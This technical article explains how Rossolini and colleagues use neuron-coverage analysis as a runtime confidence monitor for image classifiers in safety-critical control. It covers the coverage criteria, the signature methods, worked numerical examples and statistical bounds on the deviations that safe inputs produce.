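# Coverage analysis as a confidence signal for deep neural networks in safety-critical control

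## Neural networks, unsafe inputs and neuron coverage

Coverage analysis is a software testing technique that measures how much of a program a set of tests has exercised. Since 2017 researchers have applied it to deep neural networks, the trained programs that recognise objects for robots and self-driving cars. Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo, of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, put it to a different use in *Increasing the Confidence of Deep Neural Networks by Coverage Analysis* (2021). They record how a network responds internally to inputs it handles correctly, then compare each new response with that record while the network is running. The comparison yields a confidence value between 0 and 1, which accompanies the network's answer.

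Such a number is useful because networks tend to fail silently. A conventional program will often crash or return an error on an input it cannot handle, whereas a network returns an answer in the usual format, frequently with a high score.

### Layers, neurons and activations

A network consists of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies the numbers arriving from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function $\phi$. Neuron $j$ of layer $k$ therefore outputs

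$$v_{k,j} = \phi\Big(b_{k,j} + \sum_h w_{k,h,j}\, v_{k-1,h}\Big).$$

A neuron's output is called its activation. The most common activation function, ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves a positive weighted sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network makes few errors on labelled examples. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the last holds one number per class. The layers in between are called hidden layers.

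*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses an example network small enough to calculate by hand. It has two inputs, followed by two hidden layers of three neurons each, and all biases are 0. The neurons in the first hidden layer have weights (4, 1), (0, −2) and (−1, 1). The input (0, 1) gives the sums 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1. The first neuron in the second hidden layer has weights 2, −7 and 1, so its activation is 2×1 − 7×0 + 1×1 = 3. The other rows below are calculated in the same way.

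| Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.8, 1.2, 0 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.5, 0, 0 | 1, 1.5, 0 |
| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.9, 0, 0.4 | 2.2, 0.7, 2.7 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 8 |
| (0, −1) | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 12, 8 |

### Why a high score is no proof

In a classifier, a function called softmax converts the last layer's numbers $f_1, \dots, f_m$ into scores:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r}}.$$

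Softmax converts outputs of 2, 1 and 0 into scores of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The scores always sum to 1, so the classifier cannot output "I don't know", as Rossolini and colleagues point out. A network trained on the ten digits and given a picture of a shoe must still divide a total score of 1 among the digits. It could give each digit 0.1, but *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) notes that such an even spread is uncommon in practice.

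Softmax also discards information. Only the differences between the outputs matter, so 102, 101 and 100 give exactly the same scores as 2, 1 and 0. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, using two images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network classified the easy image correctly with a score of 1.0. It misclassified the hard one with a score of 0.998, ranking the true class 27th. The raw outputs differed much more. The logarithm of the sum of their exponentials was 32.49 for the easy image and 14.08 for the hard one.

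*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical explanation for high scores on such inputs. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes one linear function in each. When an input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually stays in a single region. There the gaps between the class outputs grow in proportion to the factor, and the exponentials in the softmax function push the top score towards 1. Under a mild condition on the weights, this happens for almost every starting input.

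Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but the effect still occurs. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a digit classifier was 99.9% confident, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. The classifier was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the resulting images.

The score still has some value, because correct answers tend to receive higher scores than wrong ones, which is the main finding of *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. But the scores are often too close together to distinguish the two easily. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median top score above 0.99999 for a classifier trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, so at least half of the inputs score between 0.99999 and 1.

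### Three kinds of unsafe input

An unsafe input is one on which nobody should trust the network's output, whatever the cause. The causes differ enough to need separate names.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a network misclassify it. In 2018 Hein and colleagues altered handwritten digits by changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Their ordinary digit classifier gave the altered images a mean top score of 0.999, against 0.991 for the originals, so the score was higher where the classifier was less reliable. The alteration does not have to look like noise. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) used an automated search for failures and found a road photograph on which a steering network correctly turned left, but on a slightly darker version the network turned right, into the guardrail.

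An out-of-distribution input, such as a brain scan given to a classifier of everyday photographs, is unlike the data the network was trained on. Hein and colleagues tested a digit classifier whose mean top score was 0.654 for pictures of clothing and 0.821 for handwritten letters. Clothing is therefore fairly easy to separate from digits by score alone, but letters, which share strokes with digits, are harder.

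A network can also get ordinary inputs wrong. The same classifier misclassified 51 of its 10,000 test digits (0.51%), although they were unaltered and came from the same source as the training data. The CIFAR-100 photograph with a score of 0.998 is another example.

The categories of unsafe input overlap, since either dusk or a search algorithm could darken an image of a road. But the distinction matters when judging a detector. Rossolini and colleagues criticise most earlier defences for targeting specific classes of adversarial example and missing other unsafe inputs.

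### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Statement coverage, the simplest form of code coverage, is the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. Branch coverage is stricter because tests must take every branch of each "if". Suppose a fault occurs only when a 32-bit input equals one particular value. A random test has about one chance in four billion of triggering it, but a coverage report will show that the faulty line has never run.

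*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a space-software standard that requires 100% statement coverage at its two critical levels. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) explains that guidance for the most critical avionics software calls for a stricter criterion developed at NASA, modified condition/decision coverage. The survey illustrates it with the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". Two tests are enough to make this decision come out once true and once false, but the NASA criterion takes four, because the tests must show each of the three conditions changing the outcome on its own. Measuring coverage can show that something remains untested, but even full coverage does not prove a program correct.

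Applied to a network's code, these measures are nearly useless. The code is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, and every input runs through practically all of it. Pei and colleagues checked this on fifteen networks. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed 100% of the code lines in every case. What distinguishes one input from another is the activations, so they proposed counting neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one input in the test set $T$:

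$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t\}|}{|N|},$$

where $N$ is the set of neurons. (The formula printed in the paper has "for all" in place of "there exists", but the text and the experiments use "at least one".) By this measure, with a threshold of 0.75, the same ten inputs never covered more than 34% of a network.

In the table above, the input (0.1, 0) gives the first neuron of the second hidden layer an activation of 0.8, and (0.1, 0.5) gives it an activation of 2.2. Both inputs therefore cover the neuron when the threshold is 0, but only (0.1, 0.5) covers it when the threshold is 1.

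When all six hidden neurons count, three inputs are enough to reach 100% coverage at threshold 0. The input (0, 1) covers four neurons, (0.1, 0) adds a fifth and (0, −1) adds the last. This is a weakness of the measure, because three inputs are not a thorough test. Sun and colleagues make the same objection about real networks, where a few training inputs can reach 100%.

A higher threshold makes coverage harder to achieve, but the choice of threshold is arbitrary and can greatly change the result. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran the standard test digits through LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, and measured 100% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 24% at 0.75. For a network that tracks the centre line of an airport runway, coverage at the same thresholds was 68% and 53%.

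### The DeepGauge criteria

Neuron coverage does not distinguish between activations of 0.8 and 3. Ma and colleagues wanted finer distinctions, and two of the three criteria described here are based on each neuron's lowest and highest activations on the training data, $\mathrm{low}_n$ and $\mathrm{high}_n$. Suppose that these are 0.5 and 2.5 for the neuron above.

k-multisection coverage divides this range into $k$ equal sections and counts how many of them the test set reaches. With $k = 4$, each section is 0.5 wide. The first three inputs in the table produce 0.8, 1 and 2.2, which fall in the first, second and fourth sections, so the neuron's coverage is 3/4. Only an activation between 1.5 and 2 would complete it. For a whole network, the measure is the number of sections reached, summed over all neurons, divided by $k \times |N|$. In practice the sections are far narrower: Ma and colleagues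 used 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron.

Neuron boundary coverage is the share of corner regions that the tests reach. Each neuron has two such regions outside its range, one below $\mathrm{low}_n$ and one above $\mathrm{high}_n$, which makes $2|N|$ in total. The first three inputs reach neither region of the example neuron. The input (0, 1) produces 3, which is above 2.5, and raises coverage to 1/2. The input (0, −1) produces 0, which is below 0.5, and raises it to 1. Full coverage is impossible for many ReLU neurons. If any training input gave the neuron an activation of 0, its lower limit is 0, and ReLU cannot output anything smaller.

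Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that are among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one test input. It depends on a neuron's rank, not on the training range. The example neuron is never the most active of the three neurons in its layer, so with $k = 1$ none of the five inputs covers it. With $k = 2$ the input in the first row covers it, because its value of 0.8 is second to 1.2.

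In one of the 2018 measurements, ordinary test digits, with no adversarial examples, reached 43.3% of the corner regions in LeNet-1 and 8.6% in the larger LeNet-5. Usman and colleagues later measured only 0.87% for a LeNet-1 on the standard test digits, so the figure evidently depends a good deal on the particular network and how the neurons are counted. Even so, normal inputs sometimes push neurons outside their training range, so a single excursion during monitoring is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

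### From testing a set to checking one input

All these criteria evaluate a set of tests. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, set a basic requirement that coverage never falls when a test is added, because a new test cannot undo what earlier ones exercised. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers and found three main uses: generating new test inputs, selecting which inputs to test or label first, and judging whether a test set is adequate. The value of coverage is disputed even for these purposes. In language models, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, found that erroneous inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than merely noisy ones.

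A coverage analyzer is a kind of monitor, a component that checks a network's inputs, activations or outputs while the network runs. It measures whether an individual input produces familiar activations. This differs from coverage testing, which is done before deployment to measure whether a test set is thorough.

If a neuron with a training range of 0.5 to 2.5 outputs 3, that is a good result in testing because it increases coverage. During monitoring, the same output is a reason to lower the confidence value, and perhaps for the control system to switch to a simpler, safe controller.

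Rossolini and colleagues stress that running a test criterion on live inputs would not be enough. A coverage percentage describes a set of inputs and does not show whether any one of them can be trusted. The analyzer therefore compares each live input against a signature, a stored summary of the activations that trusted inputs produced, kept separately for each class.

A 2017 experiment by Pei and colleagues suggests why separate records for each digit make sense. They fed pairs of digit images to LeNet-5, which has 268 neurons, and found that about 84 were active for a typical image. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for two images of different digits. When the network labels an image as an 8, it is therefore more informative to compare the image's activations with those typical of an 8 than with those of digits in general.

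## Recording trusted activation ranges and scoring a new input

Single-Range Coverage is the simplest of four methods by Rossolini and colleagues that keep a separate record for each class. For each class, it stores the lowest and highest activation of every neuron on trusted inputs. When a new input arrives, the analyzer counts the neurons outside their stored range and converts the count into a confidence value. The range comes from the neuron boundary coverage of Ma and colleagues, who computed one range per neuron over all the training data instead of one per class. Two of the other three methods keep richer signatures, but all four have an offline phase before deployment and an online phase while the network runs.

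### The offline phase

The offline phase starts with a trained network and its training data. Rossolini and colleagues ran the training images through the network and formed a trusted set from those it classified correctly with a softmax score above 0.9. They did this for MNIST (handwritten digits) and F-MNIST (items of clothing), which each have 60,000 small greyscale training images in ten classes. The trusted sets contained 59,309 of the digits (98.8%) and 52,680 of the clothing images (87.8%).

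The filter therefore removes very few digit images, and an image can pass it without being typical. The network learned from these same images, so it may well give a badly drawn 8 the right label with a high score, and that image would then help define what a normal 8 looks like.

Both datasets use the same small network design, modelled on LeNet-4. Its first layer is convolutional, which means it slides small filters across the image. Each of its 20 filters covers 5 × 5 pixels and fits into a 28 × 28 image at 24 × 24 positions. Every position of every filter counts as a neuron, so the layer has 20 × 24 × 24 = 11,520 neurons. A pooling step then keeps the largest of every four neighbouring values, and 50 further filters produce 50 × 8 × 8 = 3,200 activations. The last hidden layer adds 500 more. The analyzer therefore monitors 15,220 neurons, all of them after ReLU. Rossolini (2025) acknowledges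 in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Trustworthy AI*, that these networks and datasets are only a baseline compared with the state of the art.

Rossolini and colleagues read the activations by inserting "coverage layers" into the network. These layers pass their input on unchanged, so the network produces the same outputs with or without the analyzer.

The software splits the trusted set $S$ into one subset $S_i$ per class. For neuron $j$ of layer $k$ it then stores

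$$v^{\min}_{i,k,j} = \min_{x \in S_i} v_{k,j}(x), \qquad v^{\max}_{i,k,j} = \max_{x \in S_i} v_{k,j}(x).$$

The signature of class $i$ is the collection of these pairs for all monitored neurons. Storing two limits for each of 15,220 neurons in each of ten classes takes 304,400 numbers, however many trusted images there are. The software can process the trusted set in batches and merge the results, because the minimum over two batches is the smaller of the two batch minima.

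### The online phase

For a new input $x$, the analyzer first takes the class $\hat{y}$ that the network has predicted. It has no access to the true class. It then looks up the signature of $\hat{y}$ and counts the neurons whose activation lies outside the stored range:

$$\eta = \big|\{(k,j) : v_{k,j}(x) \notin [v^{\min}_{\hat{y},k,j},\, v^{\max}_{\hat{y},k,j}]\}\big|.$$

The six-neuron network from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the trusted set for one class consists of the inputs (0.1, 0), (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5), and the network assigns three new inputs to that class.

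| | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored ranges | 0.4–0.9, 0–0, 0–0.4 | 0.8–2.2, 0.7–1.5, 0–2.7 | |
| New input (0.1, 0.3) | 0.7, 0, 0.2 | 1.6, 1.1, 1.1 | 0 |
| New input (0.1, 0.6) | 1, 0, 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 3.5 | 5 |
| New input (0, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 8 | 5 |

The input (0.1, 0.3) lies between trusted inputs and produces no deviations. The input (0.1, 0.6) is only slightly beyond the trusted input (0.1, 0.5), yet five of the six neurons leave their ranges. The input (0, 1), which is much further away, also produces five deviations.

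The confidence value is

$$c = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\eta \ln 2}{\tau_{\hat{y}}}\right) = 2^{-\eta/\tau_{\hat{y}}},$$

where $\tau_{\hat{y}}$ is the threshold for the predicted class. The version with the power of 2 is easier to read: with no deviations $c$ is 1, and every additional $\tau$ deviations halve it. When $\eta = \tau$, the confidence value is exactly 0.5.

| Neurons out of range (η) | c with τ = 5 | c with τ = 10 | c with τ = 20 |
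|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 63 | 0.0002 | 0.013 | 0.11 |

A larger threshold makes the confidence value fall more slowly. The formula in the 2021 paper is correct, but Rossolini and colleagues wrongly state in the text that a higher threshold makes the function go to zero faster, and Rossolini repeats the sentence in the thesis. Later in the paper, Rossolini and colleagues lower the thresholds to catch more adversarial examples, which only works if a small $\tau$ is the strict setting. Anyone implementing the method from the prose alone could tune it in the wrong direction.

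Rossolini and colleagues give two reasons for using the exponential. It maps the count to the same 0-to-1 scale as a softmax score, and it keeps the confidence high when only a few neurons are out of range. The shape of the curve does not affect a plain accept-or-reject decision, because $c$ is at least 0.5 exactly when $\eta$ is at most $\tau$. That decision depends instead on the value of $\tau$, which they set separately for each class by calibrating on safe and unsafe examples.

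### An 8 and a false 6

The paper illustrates the method with two images. For simplicity, the analyzer monitors only the first convolutional block and every threshold is 10.

One image is an ordinary 8 that is not in the trusted set. The network classifies it correctly with a softmax score of 0.974. Two neurons have activations outside the ranges for class 8, so $c = 2^{-0.2} = 0.87$.

The other is an adversarial example made with the fast gradient sign method. This attack shifts each pixel by a small fixed amount, here 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction increases the network's error. The network labels the image a 6 with a score of 0.918. The image puts 63 neurons outside the ranges in the signature for class 6, so $c = 2^{-6.3} = 0.013$.

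Both softmax scores are above 0.9, the cut-off for the trusted set, so a filter that used only these scores would accept both images. The confidence values, however, differ by a factor of nearly 70.

There are two plausible explanations for the 63 deviations. The altered image may still have the strokes of another digit, in which case filters that respond to edges would activate in places where a 6 has no strokes. Or the attack may have left faint noise on a background that is perfectly black in the trusted images, which would cause deviations from the signature of any class. Counting the original image's deviations from the class 6 signature would help to separate the two explanations. The distinction matters because harmless camera noise on a black background could also cause deviations.

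### How many deviations a safe input should produce

Two deviations look harmless and 63 look alarming, but compared with what? A short calculation gives a baseline.

Suppose one neuron's range for a class comes from $n$ trusted inputs, and a new, safe input of the same class arrives. If the $n + 1$ inputs are exchangeable, meaning that nothing about their activations depends on which came last, each is equally likely to produce the highest activation. The new activation therefore exceeds the stored maximum with a probability of at most $1/(n+1)$, and the probability can be lower because ties are possible and a tie is not a deviation. The same bound holds for the minimum, so the new activation is outside the range with a probability of at most $2/(n+1)$.

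Expected values add up even when the neurons are strongly correlated. For $N$ monitored neurons,

$$E[\eta] \le \frac{2N}{n+1}.$$

The digit classifier has 15,220 monitored neurons and an average of about 5,930 trusted images per class, so the limit is 30,440 / 5,931, or about 5.1. ReLU outputs are never negative, so if every neuron was at 0 for at least one trusted image of the class, none can fall below its range, and the limit drops to about 2.6.

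So the ordinary 8's two deviations are unremarkable. For the 11,520 neurons of the first layer alone, the limit on the average number of deviations is 3.9. If the analyzer in the example read the values after pooling, which keeps one in four, the limit is about 1.

The limit rises in proportion to the number of monitored neurons and falls as the number of trusted inputs per class grows:

| Monitored activations | Trusted inputs per class | Limit on the average η |
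|---|---|---|
| 15,220 (digit classifier) | 5,930 | 5.1 |
| 15,220 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 15,220 | 100 | 301 |
| 94,059 (ResNet-50, one per channel) | 1,000 | 188 |
| 3,211,264 (first layer of VGG-19) | 1,000 | 6,416 |

ResNet-50 and VGG-19 are image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Ma and colleagues report 94,059 neurons for ResNet-50 and 16,168 for VGG-19. They evidently count each channel, meaning all the outputs of one filter, as a single neuron, whereas Rossolini and colleagues count every position separately. Counted by position, the first layer of VGG-19 alone, with 64 filters and 224 × 224 positions, has 3.2 million activations. A threshold of 10 would be useless there, since an ordinary photograph could have thousands of deviations.

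The calculation limits the average number of deviations per safe input, but not how widely the counts vary. If every safe input had roughly the same count, a higher threshold would be enough to handle a high average. But in the six-neuron example, five neurons left their ranges at once, and in a real network an unusual but harmless image can push hundreds out of range. An average of 5 could mean that nearly all safe images have five deviations, or that 99 in 100 have none and the last has 500. Markov's inequality uses only the average, so it guarantees only that at most 47% of safe digits have 11 or more deviations and would be rejected at $\tau = 10$. It also allows up to 6% of safe images to reach 63 deviations in the first layer. The real shares are probably much smaller, but they have to be measured.

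### Are new inputs really exchangeable with trusted ones?

There are two reasons for doubt. The trusted set consists of images the network was trained on, and the network may respond a little differently to new ones. The trusted set also excludes images that the network classifies correctly with a score below 0.9. A hard but correctly classified image is a safe input, but the signature was built without images like it, so it may produce more deviations than the formula allows.

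Ma and colleagues published measurements in 2018 that can be used to check the first of these. They recorded each neuron's highest activation on the 60,000 MNIST training images, then the share of neurons that exceeded that maximum on at least one of the 10,000 test images. If training and test images are exchangeable, the highest of the 70,000 values belongs to a test image with probability 1/7, so the share should be about 14.3%. The measured shares were close to this for LeNet-4 (13.5%) and LeNet-5 (14.9%). LeNet-1 reached 38.5%, but it has only 52 neurons by their count, so a few unusual images could account for the excess.

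The measured and expected shares do not agree on ImageNet. Ma and colleagues used 5,000 test images and gave the training set size as over 1.4 million, so the expected share is below 0.4%. They measured 4.6% for VGG-19 and 4.7% for ResNet-50, more than ten times as much. This comparison assumes that the ranges came from the whole training set, which they state explicitly only for MNIST. If the ranges did, large networks respond noticeably differently to new photographs than to those they were trained on, and the limits in the last two rows of the table above are too low. Recording the ranges on images held back from training would avoid the problem but would leave fewer images per class.

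### Outliers and margins

A neuron's recorded minimum and maximum depend only on the two most extreme trusted inputs. If a neuron stays between 0.5 and 3 for 5,929 images of an 8 but reaches 10 for one strange image, the stored range is 0.5 to 10, and an adversarial example that drives the neuron to 9 goes undetected. Adding trusted images can widen a range but never narrow it, so a larger trusted set produces fewer false alarms but also lets more unsafe inputs go undetected.

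The software can limit the effect of outliers by discarding the $r$ highest and $r$ lowest activations of each neuron, but this raises the upper limit on the probability of a deviation to $2(r+1)/(n+1)$. Discarding nine at each end protects the range from a handful of outliers but raises the limit on the average count for the digit classifier from 5 to 51, so the threshold would have to rise too.

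Other designs widen the range instead. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a monitor that subtracts a fixed margin δ from every minimum and adds it to every maximum. That monitor rejects an input if even one neuron is out of range, so a margin matters more for it than for a method that counts deviations.

In their 2018 measurements, Ma and colleagues widened every range in LeNet-5 by half of the neuron's standard deviation at each end. The share of corner regions that ordinary test digits reached fell from 8.6% to 1.7%, so most excursions by safe images are small. However, the margin also greatly reduced the measured effect of an attack. Adding adversarial examples that alter only a few pixels raised the share by 4.8 percentage points, to 13.4%, with the original ranges, and by only 1.3 points with the wider ones.

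### Gaps inside the range

Some people write a 7 with a bar through the stem and some without. A neuron that responds to the bar might output about 3 for barred 7s and about 0 for unbarred ones. Its stored range would then be about 0 to 3, so an activation of 1.5 would count as normal even though no trusted image produced a value close to 1.5.

A set of ranges, one per neuron, describes a box in the space of activations. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) adds a resolution to the box to measure how well it represents the data inside it; a box with large empty areas represents the data poorly.

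Empty areas also arise even when no neuron's range has gaps. In the six-neuron example, the third neuron of the first hidden layer reached 0.4 only when the first neuron was at 0.9. Single-Range Coverage would still accept activations of 0.4, 0 and 0.4 in that layer, because it checks each neuron separately.

Using several smaller boxes per class leaves less empty space. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) argue that a single box rarely represents real data efficiently. They divide each class into clusters of similar inputs, record ranges for each cluster, and score a new input by its lowest count of deviations among the clusters of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, more clusters improved detection. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, more clusters made it slightly harder to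 recognise images that resemble the training data. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute this to noisy extremes in small clusters, and the formula for deviations supports that explanation. Their default setting divides 500 images into 22 clusters of about 23 images each, and a range based on 23 values misses up to one new value in twelve.

### Every deviation counts the same

The count ignores how far a neuron's activation is out of range. With an upper limit of 2.5, activations of 2.51 and 250 each add 1 to $\eta$. This loss of information seems to matter little. Yahiaoui and colleagues compared a count with the summed distance from the range, using AUROC, the probability that a random out-of-distribution image looks more anomalous than a random normal one. For images very unlike the training data, the count scored 94.5% and the distance 95.2% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the count scored 88.0%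 and the distance 87.3%. However, they rescaled most activations first, which limits how large a distance can become, and they did not test adversarial examples.

Every out-of-range neuron also adds the same amount to the count, whichever layer it is in. In the digit classifier, 76% of the monitored neurons are in the first layer, which responds to simple local patterns such as edges, and 3% are in the last hidden layer, on which the answer directly depends. A pixel can lie in 25 of the first layer's 5 × 5 patches, and 20 filters are applied to each patch, so one pixel can affect up to 500 first-layer neurons. A speck of dust where the trusted images are always black could push many of these neurons out of range without changing the answer.

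Moving a digit slightly to one side has a similar effect, because each neuron's range applies to one position in the image. For this reason, Yahiaoui and colleagues consider it a mistake to monitor every position. They summarise each channel by its lowest and highest values and the fraction of positions where it is active. Summarising the digit classifier's 70 channels this way, while still monitoring each of the 500 neurons in the last hidden layer, would reduce the number of monitored values from 15,220 to 710. The average safe image would then have at most 0.24 deviations.

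They also suggest weighting each range by the channel's importance for the prediction, but haven't tried it. Dropping the early layers instead is risky. When Yahiaoui and colleagues added the last three convolutional layers of each block to a monitor that had used only the final hidden layer, AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 83.5% to 90.0% for images very unlike the training data, but fell from 79.6% to 77.1% for images that resembled it. The best weights therefore depend on which kind of unsafe input the analyzer has to detect.

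## Comparing by sub-range, rank and nearest neighbour, and what each costs

Single-Range Coverage treats common and rare activations alike and never checks whether a combination of activations is familiar. Rossolini and colleagues tested three alternatives. Multi-Range Coverage records how often each neuron's activation falls in each part of its range. Neuron Rank Coverage records which neurons are usually the most active. k-Nearest Neighbours Coverage keeps all the activations of every trusted input and finds those most similar to the new input's. For the same small classifier, the signature takes about 0.7 MB with Neuron Rank Coverage and 3.4 GB with k-Nearest Neighbours Coverage.

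### Multi-Range Coverage

This method adapts the k-multisection coverage of Ma and colleagues. In the offline phase, the software divides each neuron's stored range for each class into $Q$ equal sub-ranges. It then goes through the trusted inputs again, counts how many fall into each sub-range, and divides that count by the number of trusted inputs in the class to get a frequency $\lambda^q$.

In the online phase, the analyzer finds the sub-range $q^*$ that contains the new activation and charges the neuron a cost:

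$$\Theta_{k,j}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v_{k,j}(x) \text{ is outside the stored range,} \\ 1 - \lambda^{q^*}_{\hat{y},k,j} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The sum of these costs over all monitored neurons replaces the count $\eta$ in the exponential formula.

Suppose the neuron from the previous section that responds to the bar through a 7 has a range of 0 to 3.2 over 1,000 trusted 7s, and $Q$ is 4.

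| Activation | Trusted 7s | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | 700 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.6 to 2.4 | 60 | 0.94 |
| 2.4 to 3.2 | 240 | 0.76 |
| Outside the range | 0 | 1 |

An activation of 1.5, which lies in the gap between barred and unbarred 7s and which Single-Range Coverage accepts, now gets the same penalty as one outside the range. But ordinary 7s are penalised too. An unbarred 7 gets a penalty of 0.30, and a barred one gets 0.76, even though almost a quarter of the trusted 7s have activations in the same sub-range. The penalty is 0 only when the activations of all the trusted inputs fall in the same sub-range as the new one.

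If new 7s follow the same frequencies, this neuron's average penalty is $1 - \sum_q (\lambda^q)^2$, or 0.45. For a neuron whose activations are spread evenly, it is $1 - 1/Q$. Rossolini and colleagues tried $Q = 16$ and $Q = 32$, which give 0.94 and 0.97, so a normal activation of such a neuron gets almost the same penalty as an impossible one.

These values add up over a whole network. Suppose they averaged 0.45 across all 15,220 monitored neurons in the digit classifier. An ordinary digit would then have an $\eta$ of about 6,830, compared with an average of at most 5 under Single-Range Coverage, and the threshold would also have to be in the thousands. The 63 out-of-range neurons of the false 6 would add only about 35 to the total. With a threshold of 7,500, the confidence value would fall from 0.532 to 0.530.

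The real effect is probably less extreme. Many first-layer neurons receive only black background and never vary, so they add no penalty on a clean image, and an attack also moves activations into rarer sub-ranges without pushing them outside every sub-range. Still, unless the penalty for unsafe inputs is several times that for safe ones, any threshold between the two leaves safe inputs with a confidence value not far above 0.5. A value of 0.6 therefore means something different under this method than under Single-Range Coverage. Dividing each frequency by the neuron's highest frequency would reduce the problem, because the most common sub-range would then add no penalty.

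The neurons that never vary also need a special case in the software, because their sub-ranges have zero width and the published algorithm divides by that width to find which sub-range an activation falls in.

### Neuron Rank Coverage

Neuron Rank Coverage, which is based on top-k coverage, uses only an activation's position in a ranking and ignores its size. For each trusted input, the software ranks the neurons within each channel from most to least active. It then stores, for each class, how often each neuron was among the top $P$.

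When a new input arrives, the analyzer ranks its activations in the same way and adds up the stored frequencies of the neurons now in the top $P$. Here a high $\eta$ is a good sign, since it means that the leading neurons are the usual ones. The formula is therefore reversed:

$$c = 1 - 2^{-\eta/\tau_{\hat{y}}}.$$

If none of the top neurons are familiar, $c$ is 0. Raising the threshold makes this method stricter but the range methods more lenient.

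The six-neuron network shows how a ranking can mislead by giving a more unusual input a higher confidence value. Each hidden layer is treated as one channel, with $P = 1$. For the trusted inputs (0.1, 0), (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5), the first neuron is always the most active in the first hidden layer. In the second hidden layer, the second neuron is most active twice and the third neuron once. The new input (0.1, 0.3) lies between trusted inputs and produced no deviations under Single-Range Coverage. But its most active neuron in the second layer is the first, which was never the most active for a trusted input, so $\eta$ is 1 + 0 = 1. The input (0.1, 0.6) put five neurons out of range, but the most active neuron in each layer was also the most active for at least one trusted input, and its $\eta$ is 1 + 1/3.

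Rossolini and colleagues found the method's detection performance unacceptable, moved its description to the supplement and left it out of their detection tables. Small shifts in the input could have contributed, because the ranking within a convolutional channel depends on where in the image the filter responds most strongly, and moving a digit by a pixel or two can change that. Ties could also have contributed, because ReLU sets many activations to exactly 0, and if fewer than $P$ neurons in a channel are active, the order of the zeros is arbitrary.

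Rankings also discard magnitude, so the order stays the same if every activation in a channel doubles. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a similar failure in an early design for a hardware monitor. The design reduced a few summary values to a short binary code that kept the direction of the vector of values but not its length. The monitor flagged 0.27% of house-number photographs given to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and wrongly flagged 0.71% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

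### k-Nearest Neighbours Coverage

In 2018 Papernot and McDaniel proposed Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which classifies an input by finding the training examples with the most similar activations. Rossolini and colleagues turned the idea into a monitor. In its offline phase, the software stores the activations of each monitored layer for every trusted input as one vector, without summarising them, together with the class.

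The online phase has three steps:

1. In each layer, the analyzer searches the stored vectors of all classes for the $G$ that are closest to the new input's vector.
2. It counts how many of those $G$ neighbours belong to the class that the network has predicted.
3. It adds the counts from all layers to obtain $\eta$.

The experiments used $G = 75$ and three layers, so $\eta$ can be at most 225. The method compares each layer's whole vector, so it can detect an unfamiliar combination of activations that are each within range. But it uses only the neighbours' classes, not their distances. Even an image of pure noise has 75 nearest neighbours in each layer, and if they all belong to the predicted class, the image gets full agreement. This may be why the method missed many out-of-distribution inputs in the tests.

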